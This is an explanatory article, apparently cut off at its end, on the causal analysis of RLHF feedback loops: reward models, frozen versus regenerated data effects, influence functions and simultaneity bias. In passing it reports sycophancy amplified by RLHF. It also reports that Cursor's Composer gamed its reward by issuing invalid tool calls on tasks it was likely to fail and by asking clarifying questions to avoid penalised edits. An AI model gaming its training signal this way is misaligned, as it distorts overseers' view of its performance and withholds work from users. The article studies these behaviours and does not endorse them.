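# Can instrumental variables identify the effect of preference data on a model that generates its own training data?

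## How does a model come to be trained on judgements of its own outputs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer has the model write responses, asks people which ones they prefer, trains a second model to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the first model to produce more of what the second one scores highly. Developers usually repeat the procedure, so the adjusted model writes the responses that people judge next. Christiano and colleagues popularised the standard recipe in 2017. RLHF had become the main way of preparing a language model for release by the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its weaknesses.

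That repetition creates a statistical problem because the preference data change the model, and the changed model changes the next batch of data, much as price and quantity in a market each depend on the other. A developer who sees a model grow more flattering while raters increasingly pick flattering answers cannot tell from that record how much each trend caused the other. Since the 1920s, economists have handled such systems with instrumental variables, which use an outside disturbance to one side of the system to estimate that side's effect on the other. No one appears to have published a study applying them to the RLHF loop, and whether they could work there depends a good deal on how the loop runs.

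### One round of training

The model under training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. It usually starts as a network pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on example answers. The developer samples two responses from the policy to the same prompt, which are then judged. The sampling has to involve chance, or the two responses would be identical. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, drew each next word-piece from the policy's five most likely candidates when collecting data, and always took the most likely one when testing.

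A rater reads both responses and picks one. The record of the prompt, the two responses and the winner is called a preference comparison. Some rating forms offer five or eight grades of preference, but developers commonly reduce these to a win or a loss, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winner only has to be better than the loser, so both responses can be wrong.

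Comparisons yield wins and losses, while training needs a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that response A beats response B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, about 73 per cent when A's score is higher by 1, and about 88 per cent when it is higher by 2.

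The reward model supplies the scores. Asghari and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts that number until the formula gives the recorded winners high probability, by minimising the average of −ln P(winner beats loser). The lower the probability the reward model gave to a recorded winner, the more that comparison changes it. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters pick the flattering answer in 60 per cent of pairs that are otherwise equal. The best-fitting gap in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of flattery, so the reward model scores a flattering answer above an equally good one that doesn't flatter.

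Last comes the policy update. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Left unchecked, this drifts towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving far from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood before the update. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity to maximise as

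$$r(A) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$$

Here π(A) is the updated policy's probability of giving response A, π_ref(A) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's average over the policy's responses is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from the reference model's.

In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses this solution as its target. Because r is divided by β, a small β can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model's behaviour. In the invented example, with β at 0.1 and a reference model that flatters half the time, a model at the ideal solution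 would flatter about 98 per cent of the time. Real training normally stops well short of the ideal.

A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. This makes little difference to the causal analysis, since the policy still learns from records of which response was preferred.

### Why developers collect fresh comparisons

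A developer could train the reward model once and keep using it, but Wolf and colleagues explain that the update moves the policy towards outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the scores become extrapolations.

Meta had this problem with the chatbot characters it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. On prompts from ordinary users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 per cent, and in a live trial the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that training had pushed the policy towards outputs that the reward model judged unreliably, and has since treated a win rate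 above 65 per cent as a warning.

In fresh comparisons, raters judge the current policy's outputs, so the reward model is trained on the kind of outputs it now has to score. Each fresh comparison also seems to be more informative. Kim and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that large enough batches of fresh comparisons shrink the error by a constant factor each round. With a method limited to samples from the starting policy, the number of comparisons needed roughly quadruples, in the worst case, each time the error is halved. Fresh comparisons help more because each update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes its next responses better suited to showing the differences that remain.

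Experiments also mostly favour training a model on its own outputs. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on preference data generated by a different model, aya-3B, with everything else held fixed. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, whereas training on EuroLLM's own outputs did better in 10 of 14 settings. Aya-3B did well when trained on its own outputs, so the data was not simply bad, though a smaller model's answers may be less useful to a larger one.

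A model's own responses aren't always the better training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) covers three models that each went through two iterations of DPO, with every ordering of own and outside responses. Own responses worked better once a model had already trained on outside ones for an iteration. In the other orderings, Zephyr did better with outside responses. So developers have good reasons to train a model on its own outputs but don't have to, and a pipeline that mixes in outside responses should have a weaker feedback loop.

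### How tightly the loop closes

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the standard distinction between offline RLHF, where the developer has only a pre-collected dataset, and online RLHF, where the developer keeps collecting comparisons during training. For causal questions, it helps to specify more precisely who wrote the responses and how soon the policy's behaviour appears in the data.

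A fixed dataset of another model's responses creates no feedback loop, because the policy being trained cannot change the data. A loop does arise if a developer chooses the dataset after seeing how an earlier version of the policy behaved. If the fixed dataset contains responses from the policy's own starting version, the starting behaviour affects the data but later behaviour does not.

Most published accounts of large pipelines describe periodic rounds in which the policy writes responses, raters compare them, and the developer retrains the reward model and updates the policy. The early Claude models and Llama 2 were trained this way, and Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. A more recent example is Meta's chatbot project, which ran 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, the team took in new user conversations, had annotators rank alternative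 replies, trained reward models and then trained the next version. The loop was somewhat weakened because the alternative replies came from a pool of models or from scripted rewriting, and filters screened pairs for differences in length and emoji count. Developers who buy comparisons from outside vendors follow a similar schedule, which Lambert describes as weekly batches over a contract of about six weeks.

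Periodic pipelines also differ in how long old data affect the model. Wolf and colleagues describe training each reward model on the latest round only, on all rounds pooled, or on a sample from each. Each new policy can start from the previous one, from the original, or from a blend. Under pooling, a comparison from round one still affects the policy in round four. Developers have a reason to pool, since it gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

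The most frequent retraining is nearly continuous. In an experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, while the periodic version did so after 25,600. Their best method, which also chose the pairs it expected to be most informative, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. A large reward model replaced the human raters, so the size of the gain with real people is unknown. In live products, the signal is more often a user's reaction to a single response, and the company behind the code editor Cursor retrains on such reactions while people use the product. Meta's team also tried reactions, including whether a user wrote back within ten minutes, but found them noisy and used two of them only to help select training examples.

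Outsiders cannot say how common each arrangement is in 2026. According to Lambert, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and nobody outside the companies knows how the newest models balance human and AI raters. Many smaller projects use no human raters. The loop remains when an AI judge replaces them, as long as the policy still writes the responses.

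### A running example: agreeing with false claims

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to endorse what a user believes at the expense of the truth. It is a convenient test case because we can measure it in both the model's behaviour and the preference data. Let behaviour, y, be how often the policy agrees with a false claim when a test prompt contains one. Let the data lean, d, be how often the more agreeable response wins when the two responses being compared differ in agreeableness. If it wins 550 of 1,000 such comparisons (invented numbers), d is 0.55.

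The influence of d on y runs through the reward model, as in the flattery arithmetic above, and there is evidence for both links. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' finding that, in existing human preference data, responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a direct measurement of reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses to each prompt that contained a misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

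The influence of y on d is easier to overlook. When a policy agrees more often, its raters see different pairs of responses. In many pairs both responses now agree, so those pairs contain little information about agreement. In the others, the agreeable response may have become more polished and persuasive, which would raise d, or so fawning that raters reject it, which would lower d. The set-up does not determine the direction of the effect. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the extent to which RLHF causes sycophancy was still unclear, and this kind of loop is one reason the question is hard to settle from training records.

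### Four terms from causal inference

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) uses a classic example, one dealer's sales of whiting at New York's Fulton fish market on 111 days in 1991 and 1992. Comparing days with high and low prices doesn't show how much less people buy when the price goes up, because strong demand raises both price and quantity. Meta's pipeline could have had the same problem. The team revised its questions to annotators in response to faults in the model and also added fine-tuning examples aimed at such faults, so a single fault could affect both the preference data and the model's behaviour.

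A variable is endogenous when the system under study determines it, so it may be correlated with unobserved causes of the outcome. The price of fish is endogenous because buyers and sellers determine it by trading. Graddy and Kennedy (2006), in *When are Supply and Demand Determined Recursively Rather than Simultaneously?*, argue that sellers hold fish back when the price is low and sell from stock when it is high, so the previous night's catch does not fix supply before trading opens. The dealer's stocks changed by 2,500 pounds on an average day, against sales of about 6,300. The data lean is endogenous too, since raters judge what the policy writes. Collecting the comparisons before the update does not help much, because whatever made the last policy agreeable often affects the next one too.

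An instrument, z, is a variable that shifts the supposed cause, is unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. At the fish market, the instrument is weather at sea. Storms make whiting harder to catch, and prices were roughly 40 per cent higher on stormy days, for reasons unrelated to how much fish people want. Using weather as the instrument, Imbens estimates that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts purchases by about 1.08 per cent, with a wide margin of error. A plain regression of quantity on price gives 0.54 per cent. For preference data, z would have to shift the comparisons towards or away from agreeable answers for reasons unconnected with the model.

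The exclusion restriction is the "only through that cause" part of the definition. It would fail at the fish market if storms at sea also brought rain that kept buyers at home, so Imbens suggests comparing days with similar weather on land. Suppose a developer randomly chooses which training runs get raters with instructions to mark down flattery. If those raters also start to favour shorter answers, and shorter answers leave less room to correct the user, the instructions change y by a route that d does not record.

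## Which effect of the preference data is being asked about?

Suppose a developer discovers that one vendor's raters favoured agreeable answers in the first round of a four-round project, and wants to know how those comparisons affected the final model. The developer could retrain without them and keep the later rounds' comparisons unchanged, or drop them and rerun the later rounds, so that a slightly different policy writes different responses for the raters to judge. Both procedures measure an effect of the vendor's first-round comparisons, but the two effects can differ in size and even in sign. The developer has to decide which one to estimate, because using an instrument doesn't settle that question.

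### Four effects of one change

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that raising the data lean d by 10 points in one round raises the same round's policy agreement rate y by 5 points. Half of any rise in y carries over to the next round, because each policy starts from the previous one. Each extra point of y also raises the next round's d by 0.4 points.

The one-round effect, a, is the effect of a round's data on the policy produced in that round. Here it is 0.5 points of y per point of d. The feedback coefficient, b, is 0.4 and measures how much a change in behaviour changes the data collected from the policy.

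Suppose we raise d by 10 points in round one only. If the later comparisons stay as recorded, the rise in y shrinks from 5 points in round one to 2.5 in round two and 1.25 in round three. That 1.25 is the frozen-data effect on the round-three policy. If the altered policy generates the later responses instead, its extra agreeableness also raises d in rounds two and three, and the regenerated-data effect on y in round three is 2.45 points.

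The long-run effect is the eventual change in y after a permanent shift. If the same 10-point push recurs in every round, y settles x points higher, where x = 0.5x + 0.5(10 + 0.4x), so x is about 16.7.

If the feedback is instead negative, with b at −0.4, the regenerated-data effect falls to 0.45 points and the long-run effect to about 7.1, while the one-round and frozen-data effects don't change. A developer could therefore know the one-round effect exactly and still be badly wrong about the long-run effect.

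### Changing labels, responses or quantity

It also matters what changes in the data. The simplest change is to the labels alone, with the same responses in every pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out what random labelling errors do to a reward model. If a response would win with probability P and errors flip a share f of the labels, it wins in the recorded data with probability

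$$(1-f)P + f(1-P)$$

In the earlier flattery example, random errors in 20 per cent of the labels would cut the flattering answer's win rate from 60 to 56 per cent and the gap in reward from 0.41 to 0.24. Errors in 40 per cent would cut the gap to 0.08. Random errors therefore weaken any bias the raters share, whereas adding raters who like flattery strengthens it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 to 40 per cent of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy, so the weakening could be substantial.

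A developer can also change which responses the raters compare. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, gave each prompt five responses, ranked from best to worst by a reward model's scores, and built training sets from different pairings. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO. When the worst response was always the loser, replacing a low-ranked winner with the best one raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always the winner, changing the loser moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. (Both results are for prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset.)

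In all of these training sets, the higher-scored response won every pair, so a data lean defined as how often that response wins would have been 100 per cent for each set. Yet the trained models differed by more than 10 points. A single number like d can miss much of what matters in the data, which is a problem for any instrument that changes the responses as well as the labels.

The choice of pairs from an existing pool also affects the trained model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, started with 160,800 labelled pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data and trained a small model on either 80,400 or 96,480 of them. At both sizes, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, pairs selected for how much they should improve the final policy produced a better model than pairs selected arbitrarily. The rule for sampling responses also matters because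 it affects which reward function is learned from the comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses this dependence for one common rule.

If a developer changes only the labels in round one of the RLHF loop, the next policy writes different responses, so the round-two data differ in both responses and labels.

The remaining possibility is to change the number of comparisons. Doubling it can leave d exactly where it was and still change the policy, because the reward model fits the raters' preferences more accurately. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

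$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. If K is not the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M and raises the gain by about 41 per cent. If K is the limit, the extra comparisons add nothing. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results. The effect of more data thus depends on a training setting that has nothing to do with the data.

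### Replaying the record and running it again

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) has the fullest treatment of the difference between frozen and regenerated data. It covers any system that learns over a fixed number of rounds and whose current state affects what it observes next. Each observation has a weight in the learning update, normally 1. At a weight of 0, the observation still happens but the learner doesn't update on it. At 1.1, the learner updates on it 10 per cent more strongly.

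Rege changes the weight of a single observation and considers two counterfactuals. Replay gives the frozen-data effect, because the altered learner learns from the same later observations as the original learner. Conditional intervention gives the regenerated-data effect, because it keeps the data up to and including the reweighted observation and then has the altered learner collect new observations.

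New observations involve chance, so the regenerated-data effect is the difference between two averages, one over the altered learner's possible futures and one over the original learner's. Everything before the altered observation has to stay fixed, because otherwise the question would no longer be about that particular observation. If the later observations were fixed too, the question would be about replay again.

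The two effects are related by a simple formula. Let c stand for one possible sequence of later observations, Q(c) for its probability, and F(c) for the final outcome it leads to, such as the final policy's agreement rate. The expected outcome is the sum of Q(c)F(c) over all such sequences. Changing the weight can alter both factors, so the product rule from calculus gives two terms:

$$\text{regenerated-data effect} = \text{average frozen-data effect} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c)$$

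Here Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes as the weight changes. The first term averages the frozen-data effect over the futures the original learner might have had. The second term corrects for the shift in future data.

With a fixed dataset, the correction is zero because later data don't depend on the learner. It is also zero if every possible future leads to the same outcome. The correction can be large only if the altered weight still affects the learner in later rounds, the new data respond to that difference, and the outcome depends on which data arrive.

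### A case where the two effects have opposite signs

Rege proves that the correction can reverse the sign of the effect, using a two-armed bandit. This is a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, that pay a reward with unknown probabilities. Let p be the learner's probability of choosing arm 1. The learner updates the log-odds of that choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a simple rule with learning rate η:

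- after a rewarded pull of arm 1, add η/p;
- after a rewarded pull of arm 0, subtract η/(1 − p);
- after an unrewarded pull, change nothing.

Dividing by the probability of the pull makes the learner update more after rare choices.

In round one, p is 0.25, so the log-odds are −ln 3, or about −1.10. The learning rate is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275. The learner pulls arm 1 and gets a reward, which adds 0.275/0.25, or about 1.10, to the log-odds. This brings the log-odds to zero and p to 0.5.

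For round two, suppose the learning rate is 2, arm 1 always gives a reward, and arm 0 gives one 90 per cent of the time. These three values are illustrative and meet the conditions of Rege's proof. If the learner pulls arm 1, the log-odds rise by 2/0.5 = 4 and p rises from 50 to 98.20 per cent. If it pulls arm 0 and gets a reward, the log-odds fall by 4 and p falls to 1.80 per cent. If it pulls arm 0 and gets no reward, p stays at 50 per cent.

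If the round-one observation gets 10 per cent more weight, the learner enters round two with log-odds of 0.11 and p at 52.74 per cent. The table shows both learners through round two, with figures calculated from the update rule.

| What happens in round two | Original chance | Original final p | Altered final p | Altered chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 pays | 50% | 98.20% | 98.02% | 52.74% |
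| Arm 0 pays | 45% | 1.80% | 1.59% | 42.53% |
| Arm 0 does not pay | 5% | 50% | 52.74% | 4.73% |

For the original learner, the average final p is 52.41 per cent. Freezing the data means combining the original chances with the altered final values, which gives an average of 52.36 per cent. By that measure, extra weight on a success with arm 1 makes the learner slightly less likely to choose arm 1. Regenerating the data means using the altered chances as well, which gives 54.87 per cent, about 2.5 points above the original.

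The frozen-data effect is negative because of the division by p. The altered learner starts round two with log-odds 0.11 higher, but a success with arm 1 adds 3.79 instead of 4, and a success with arm 0 subtracts 4.23 instead of 4. In both cases its log-odds end up slightly lower than they would have without the alteration. The regenerated-data effect is positive because the altered learner pulls arm 1 more often, and the second pull almost determines whether p ends near 98 per cent or near 2 per cent.

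For very small changes in weight, Rege's formulas give −0.0047 per unit of weight with frozen data and +0.247 with regenerated data. The correction contributes 0.252 to the regenerated-data figure, so it accounts for all of the positive effect. This is an extreme case, since a single reward in round two moves p from 50 to 98 per cent. The frozen-data effect is so close to zero that its sign hardly matters by itself, but a developer relying on replay would make the more serious error of concluding that the observation had almost no effect.

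### Why a fuller record does not help

Rege shows that even a detailed training record cannot, in general, supply the missing correction. It would not be enough to know the probability of every possible future for the original learner and exactly how the altered learner would end up if forced through each of those futures, which is far more than any real log contains.

The proof uses a system with two rounds. After round one, the learner's state is a number s, which is 0 in the original run and 0.1 if the round-one observation gets 10 per cent more weight. In round two the learner observes either a 0 or a 1, and its final state is simply whatever it observed. The probability of observing a 1 is

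$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma s}}$$

where γ is a property of the environment.

In the original run s is 0, so the probability is 50 per cent whatever γ is. Replay always shows no effect, because the recorded observation determines the final state. Every value of γ therefore produces the same record and the same replay results. But if the altered learner collects its own data, the chance of a 1 rises to about 55 per cent when γ is 2 and falls to about 45 per cent when γ is −2. For small changes in weight, the regenerated-data effect is γ/4, which could be any number.

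In this system, γ corresponds to the feedback coefficient b. The original run contains data from only one state of the learner, so we can't tell from it how the data would have responded to another. Similarly, an RLHF training log doesn't contain the comparisons that raters would have made for a policy that never existed. Filling this gap requires further information, which could be a disturbance from outside the system or an assumption about how the learner affects its data. Rege shows that known choice probabilities can be enough when the learner affects later data only through its choices.

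### When freezing the data does little harm

The correction shrinks when the learner changes slowly. For the two-armed bandit, Rege shows that the gap between the regenerated-data effect and the average frozen-data effect is at most

$$\frac{L\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\eta_u$$

Here t is the round with the altered observation, T is the last round, and η_t is the learning rate in round t. L limits how fast the outcome can change with p. The result requires p to stay between c and 1 − c, and every learning rate to be at most c/(1 − c). Because the bound multiplies two learning rates, halving every learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter.

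The gap may not be small compared with the effect itself. With a constant learning rate η and n rounds remaining, the gap is at most Ln²η²/(16c³). Rege's proof also implies that the frozen-data effect is at most Lη/(4c). The ratio of the first limit to the second is n²η/(4c²). With ten rounds left and c at 0.2, this ratio is under a tenth only if the learning rate is below about 0.00016. These limits are worst cases, and real gaps may be much smaller.

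The bound is not very reassuring for RLHF. A language model gives most possible responses a probability very close to zero, so c would be tiny. Periodic retraining changes the policy a lot between data collections. Nearly continuous retraining makes each change smaller but adds rounds, and the bound depends on n².

Rege defines a compromise effect for developers who can rerun only part of a project. The data respond to the altered learner for a set number of rounds, then are collected as the original learner would have collected them. With zero rounds of response, this is the average frozen-data effect, and with all of them it is the full regenerated-data effect. The error from stopping early is the sum of what the omitted rounds would have contributed, so a few rounds may be enough if the effect of the alteration fades quickly.

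### Influence functions answer the frozen-data question

Researchers already have a tool for tracing a model's behaviour to individual comparisons. An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one training item counted slightly more. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the model with and without each item, which is too expensive for thousands of them. The influence function approximates the answer from the model as it stands:

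$$-\nabla g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i$$

The last part, ∇ℓ_i, is the gradient of item i's training loss, which gives the direction in which the item pushes the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, which determines how far a push of a given strength moves the parameters. The first part, ∇g, converts that movement into a change in some quantity of interest g, such as the error on a set of test comparisons. The calculation holds every other training item fixed, so it estimates a frozen-data effect.

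*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the estimates could find sycophantic labels in preference data. The team flipped 4.17 per cent of the labels, roughly 625, in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that the more sycophantic response won. They then trained a reward model on the result, starting from Llama-3-8B. The quantity of interest was the reward model's error on 171 other comparisons, in which the winner was helpful and not sycophantic. A flipped label should increase that error.

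The influence score ranked a random flipped pair above a random unflipped one about 71 per cent of the time. In another test, where labels were flipped to favour longer responses, it did so 80 per cent of the time. Other scoring methods reached about 60 per cent, and guessing would give 50. In the original data, where no labels had been flipped, human checkers judged that 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores for length had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

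Min and colleagues also simulated an expert and a novice who gave different weights to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Using influence scores to adjust the novice's weights raised agreement with the expert's labels by 15.8 per cent, but raised the resulting reward model's accuracy by only 2.2 per cent.

These results support using influence functions to find suspect labels. They are weaker evidence about the size of each label's effect, because computing exact influence takes too much computation for a model this large, and the team judged the influence scores by how useful they were. The experiments also stopped at the reward model, without training a policy on its scores or having raters judge new responses from such a policy.

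Two other papers have the same scope. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives an influence function for DPO that treats the comparisons as fixed. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses influence scores to filter noisy pairs out of a reward model's training set.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapt the approach to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new training records. They warn that errors from ignoring a record's effect on later records may compound exponentially. They therefore score each record only by its effect on the update that uses the current batch, then start afresh with the next batch.

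This is close to a one-round effect, but each batch consists of the policy's own scored outputs, and training can go through many batches between two collections of human preferences. Removing the most harmful records from each batch sped up training and improved final performance in tasks ranging from simple navigation to RLHF for language models. A developer can evidently improve training one step at a time without knowing the long-run effect.

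### Who needs which effect

An auditor can use frozen data to find and correct bad labels, but needs regenerated data to say whether the released model would have behaved differently without a particular vendor. Someone choosing the next round's raters has to account for the feedback only if the choice will also affect later rounds, while someone forecasting drift always has to account for it.

| Who is asking | Question | Effect needed | What could answer it |
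|---|---|---|---|
| Someone auditing a label source | Which of its comparisons pushed the reward model towards agreement? | Frozen-data effect | Influence functions, or retraining on the corrected dataset |
| The same auditor, after a release | Would the released model agree less if the source had never contributed? | Regenerated-data effect | Rerunning the later rounds with new responses and comparisons |
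| Someone choosing next round's raters | How agreeable will the next policy be with each group of raters? | One-round effect (a) | Having each group label the same responses, then training a policy on each set of labels |
| Someone forecasting drift | Where will agreement settle if these raters stay? | Long-run effect | Estimates of a, b and how much behaviour carries over between policies |

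## Why does comparing data with behaviour give the wrong answer?

A developer could try to estimate the one-round effect from existing records by plotting each round's agreement rate y against its data lean d and fitting a straight line. The slope, which is the rise in y for each extra point of d, would measure the effect if d varied only for reasons unrelated to y. In an RLHF loop, d also varies because of the policy, which influences what raters compare, how they judge, and which of their judgements become training data.

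### How the policy gets into its own data

Raters can compare only the responses that the policy writes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) shows that the fitted reward model therefore depends on the policy that generated its data, even with unlimited comparisons. Like a chess player's Elo rating, a response's score reflects how the response fared against the alternatives it was compared with, and a different policy supplies different alternatives. The dependence would disappear if raters' choices fitted the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, because one set of scores would then explain every pairing, but real preferences needn't fit it.

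Suppose a policy can respond to a false claim with agreement, a correction or a hedge. Raters prefer agreement to a correction 60 per cent of the time and a correction to a hedge 70 per cent of the time, but split evenly between agreement and a hedge. Under the formula, the first two figures imply that raters would prefer agreement to a hedge about 78 per cent of the time, so no set of scores fits all three. The best fit is a compromise that gives more weight to the more common pairs. The table shows that fit for two policies judged by identical raters, counting a hedge as more agreeable than a correction.

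| Policy's mix of agreement, correction and hedge | Data lean d | Reward for agreement minus reward for correction |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 54% | +0.28 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 41% | −0.59 |

The first reward model favours agreement over correction and the second favours correction, although no rater has changed their mind about anything.

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one a person would choose. In the ideal case, its predictions don't depend on where the responses came from, though with limited data they still might. Munos and colleagues expect developers to be able to keep such a model from one round to the next and add to it, whereas a reward model has to be relearned. This would weaken the policy's influence on the fitted model, but d would still move because it counts wins among the pairs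 that the policy produced.

Some of what a policy does never becomes data. Cursor's coding model, Composer, reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and the company trains it on users' reactions to its work. At first the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward. Penalising a failed attempt shifts probability to other outputs, including invalid calls, which were not penalised. The team fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

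Before the fix, the training data would have made the model look better than it was. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a model fails 40 of 100 hard tasks, and the team discards 30 of those failures because they are broken calls. The data then contain 10 failures in 70 tasks, a failure rate of 14 per cent instead of 40.

Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, shows a milder form of the same selection. It proposes the next edit as a programmer types, and its training rewards suggestions that users accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The retrained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Users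 therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The acceptance rate rose mainly because the model had become more selective, but someone who saw only that rate could easily conclude that users had become keener on the suggestions.

Preference pipelines also select which records to keep. If agreeing answers tend to be shorter than corrections, a filter on length differences, like Meta's, removes many of the pairs that would show how raters feel about agreement. The number of pairs it removes depends on how the policy writes.

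The policy can also change how people judge. Raters who read its answers week after week may tire of a flattering opening, or come to expect one. It is hard to say how often this happens, but staff certainly change the standard of judgement in response to the model's behaviour, as Meta's team did with its questions to annotators. Cursor's Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team changed the reward function because the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply. After a change like that, the same output gets a different score because of what earlier versions of the model did.

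### What the fitted line measures

Two equations are enough to show what these influences do to the slope. Let u stand for everything apart from the data that affects the policy's behaviour, such as its pretraining, and let v stand for everything apart from the policy that affects the data, such as which raters happened to be working. With all quantities measured as departures from their averages,

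$$y = a\,d + u$$

$$d = b\,y + v$$

The one-round effect a is what the developer wants, and b is the feedback coefficient. Assume for now that u and v are independent. Substituting each equation into the other gives

$$y = \frac{a\,v + u}{1-ab}, \qquad d = \frac{v + b\,u}{1-ab}$$

The comparison gives the wrong answer because the formula for d includes u. When something other than the data makes the policy more agreeable, d changes too, so the slope of the fitted line partly reflects a change that the data didn't cause.

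With enough observations, the slope of the line approaches the covariance of y and d (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of d. The factor 1 − ab cancels, leaving

$$\text{slope} \;\to\; \frac{a\,\text{var}(v) + b\,\text{var}(u)}{\text{var}(v) + b^2\,\text{var}(u)}$$

If a is 0.5, b is 0.8, and u and v both have a variance of 1, the slope is 1.3/1.64, or about 0.79, which overstates the true effect by almost 60 per cent. These values are invented, and the feedback is twice as strong as in the earlier four-round example. Collecting more rounds doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.79. This kind of error is called reinforcement bias in research on other algorithms that learn from data they generate.

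The error can also go the other way. If b is −0.8, the slope is −0.3/1.64, or about −0.18. The developer would conclude that rewarding agreement makes the policy less agreeable.

The formula is also a weighted average of a and 1/b, with weights proportional to var(v) and b²var(u). The value 1/b, which is 1.25 in the example, is the slope that the raters' response to the policy would produce on its own. The estimated slope would be close to a if nearly all the variation came from the data side, and close to 1/b, which contains no information about how data affect a policy, if nearly all of it came from the policy side. In the example, the weights are 61 per cent on a and 39 per cent on 1/b.

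The economist Trygve Haavelmo worked this out for markets. In *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations* (1943), he noted that if the supply and demand curves were exact, all the observations might fall where the curves cross, and that single point isn't enough to find either slope. Disturbances spread the points out, but along both curves. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), he derived the least-squares slope for a market with linear curves and wrote that it is "simply not an estimate" of the demand slope. His formula matches the one above if a is the slope of demand and 1/b is the slope of supply.

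Haavelmo noted that the biased formula, here the fitted line, is still the right one for prediction. If d happens to be 10 points above average in some round, the best guess is that y will be 7.9 points above average, as long as the loop keeps running as before. But if a developer raises d by 10 points by deliberately changing the raters, u doesn't change, and y rises by only 5 points.

### Is the loop simultaneous at all?

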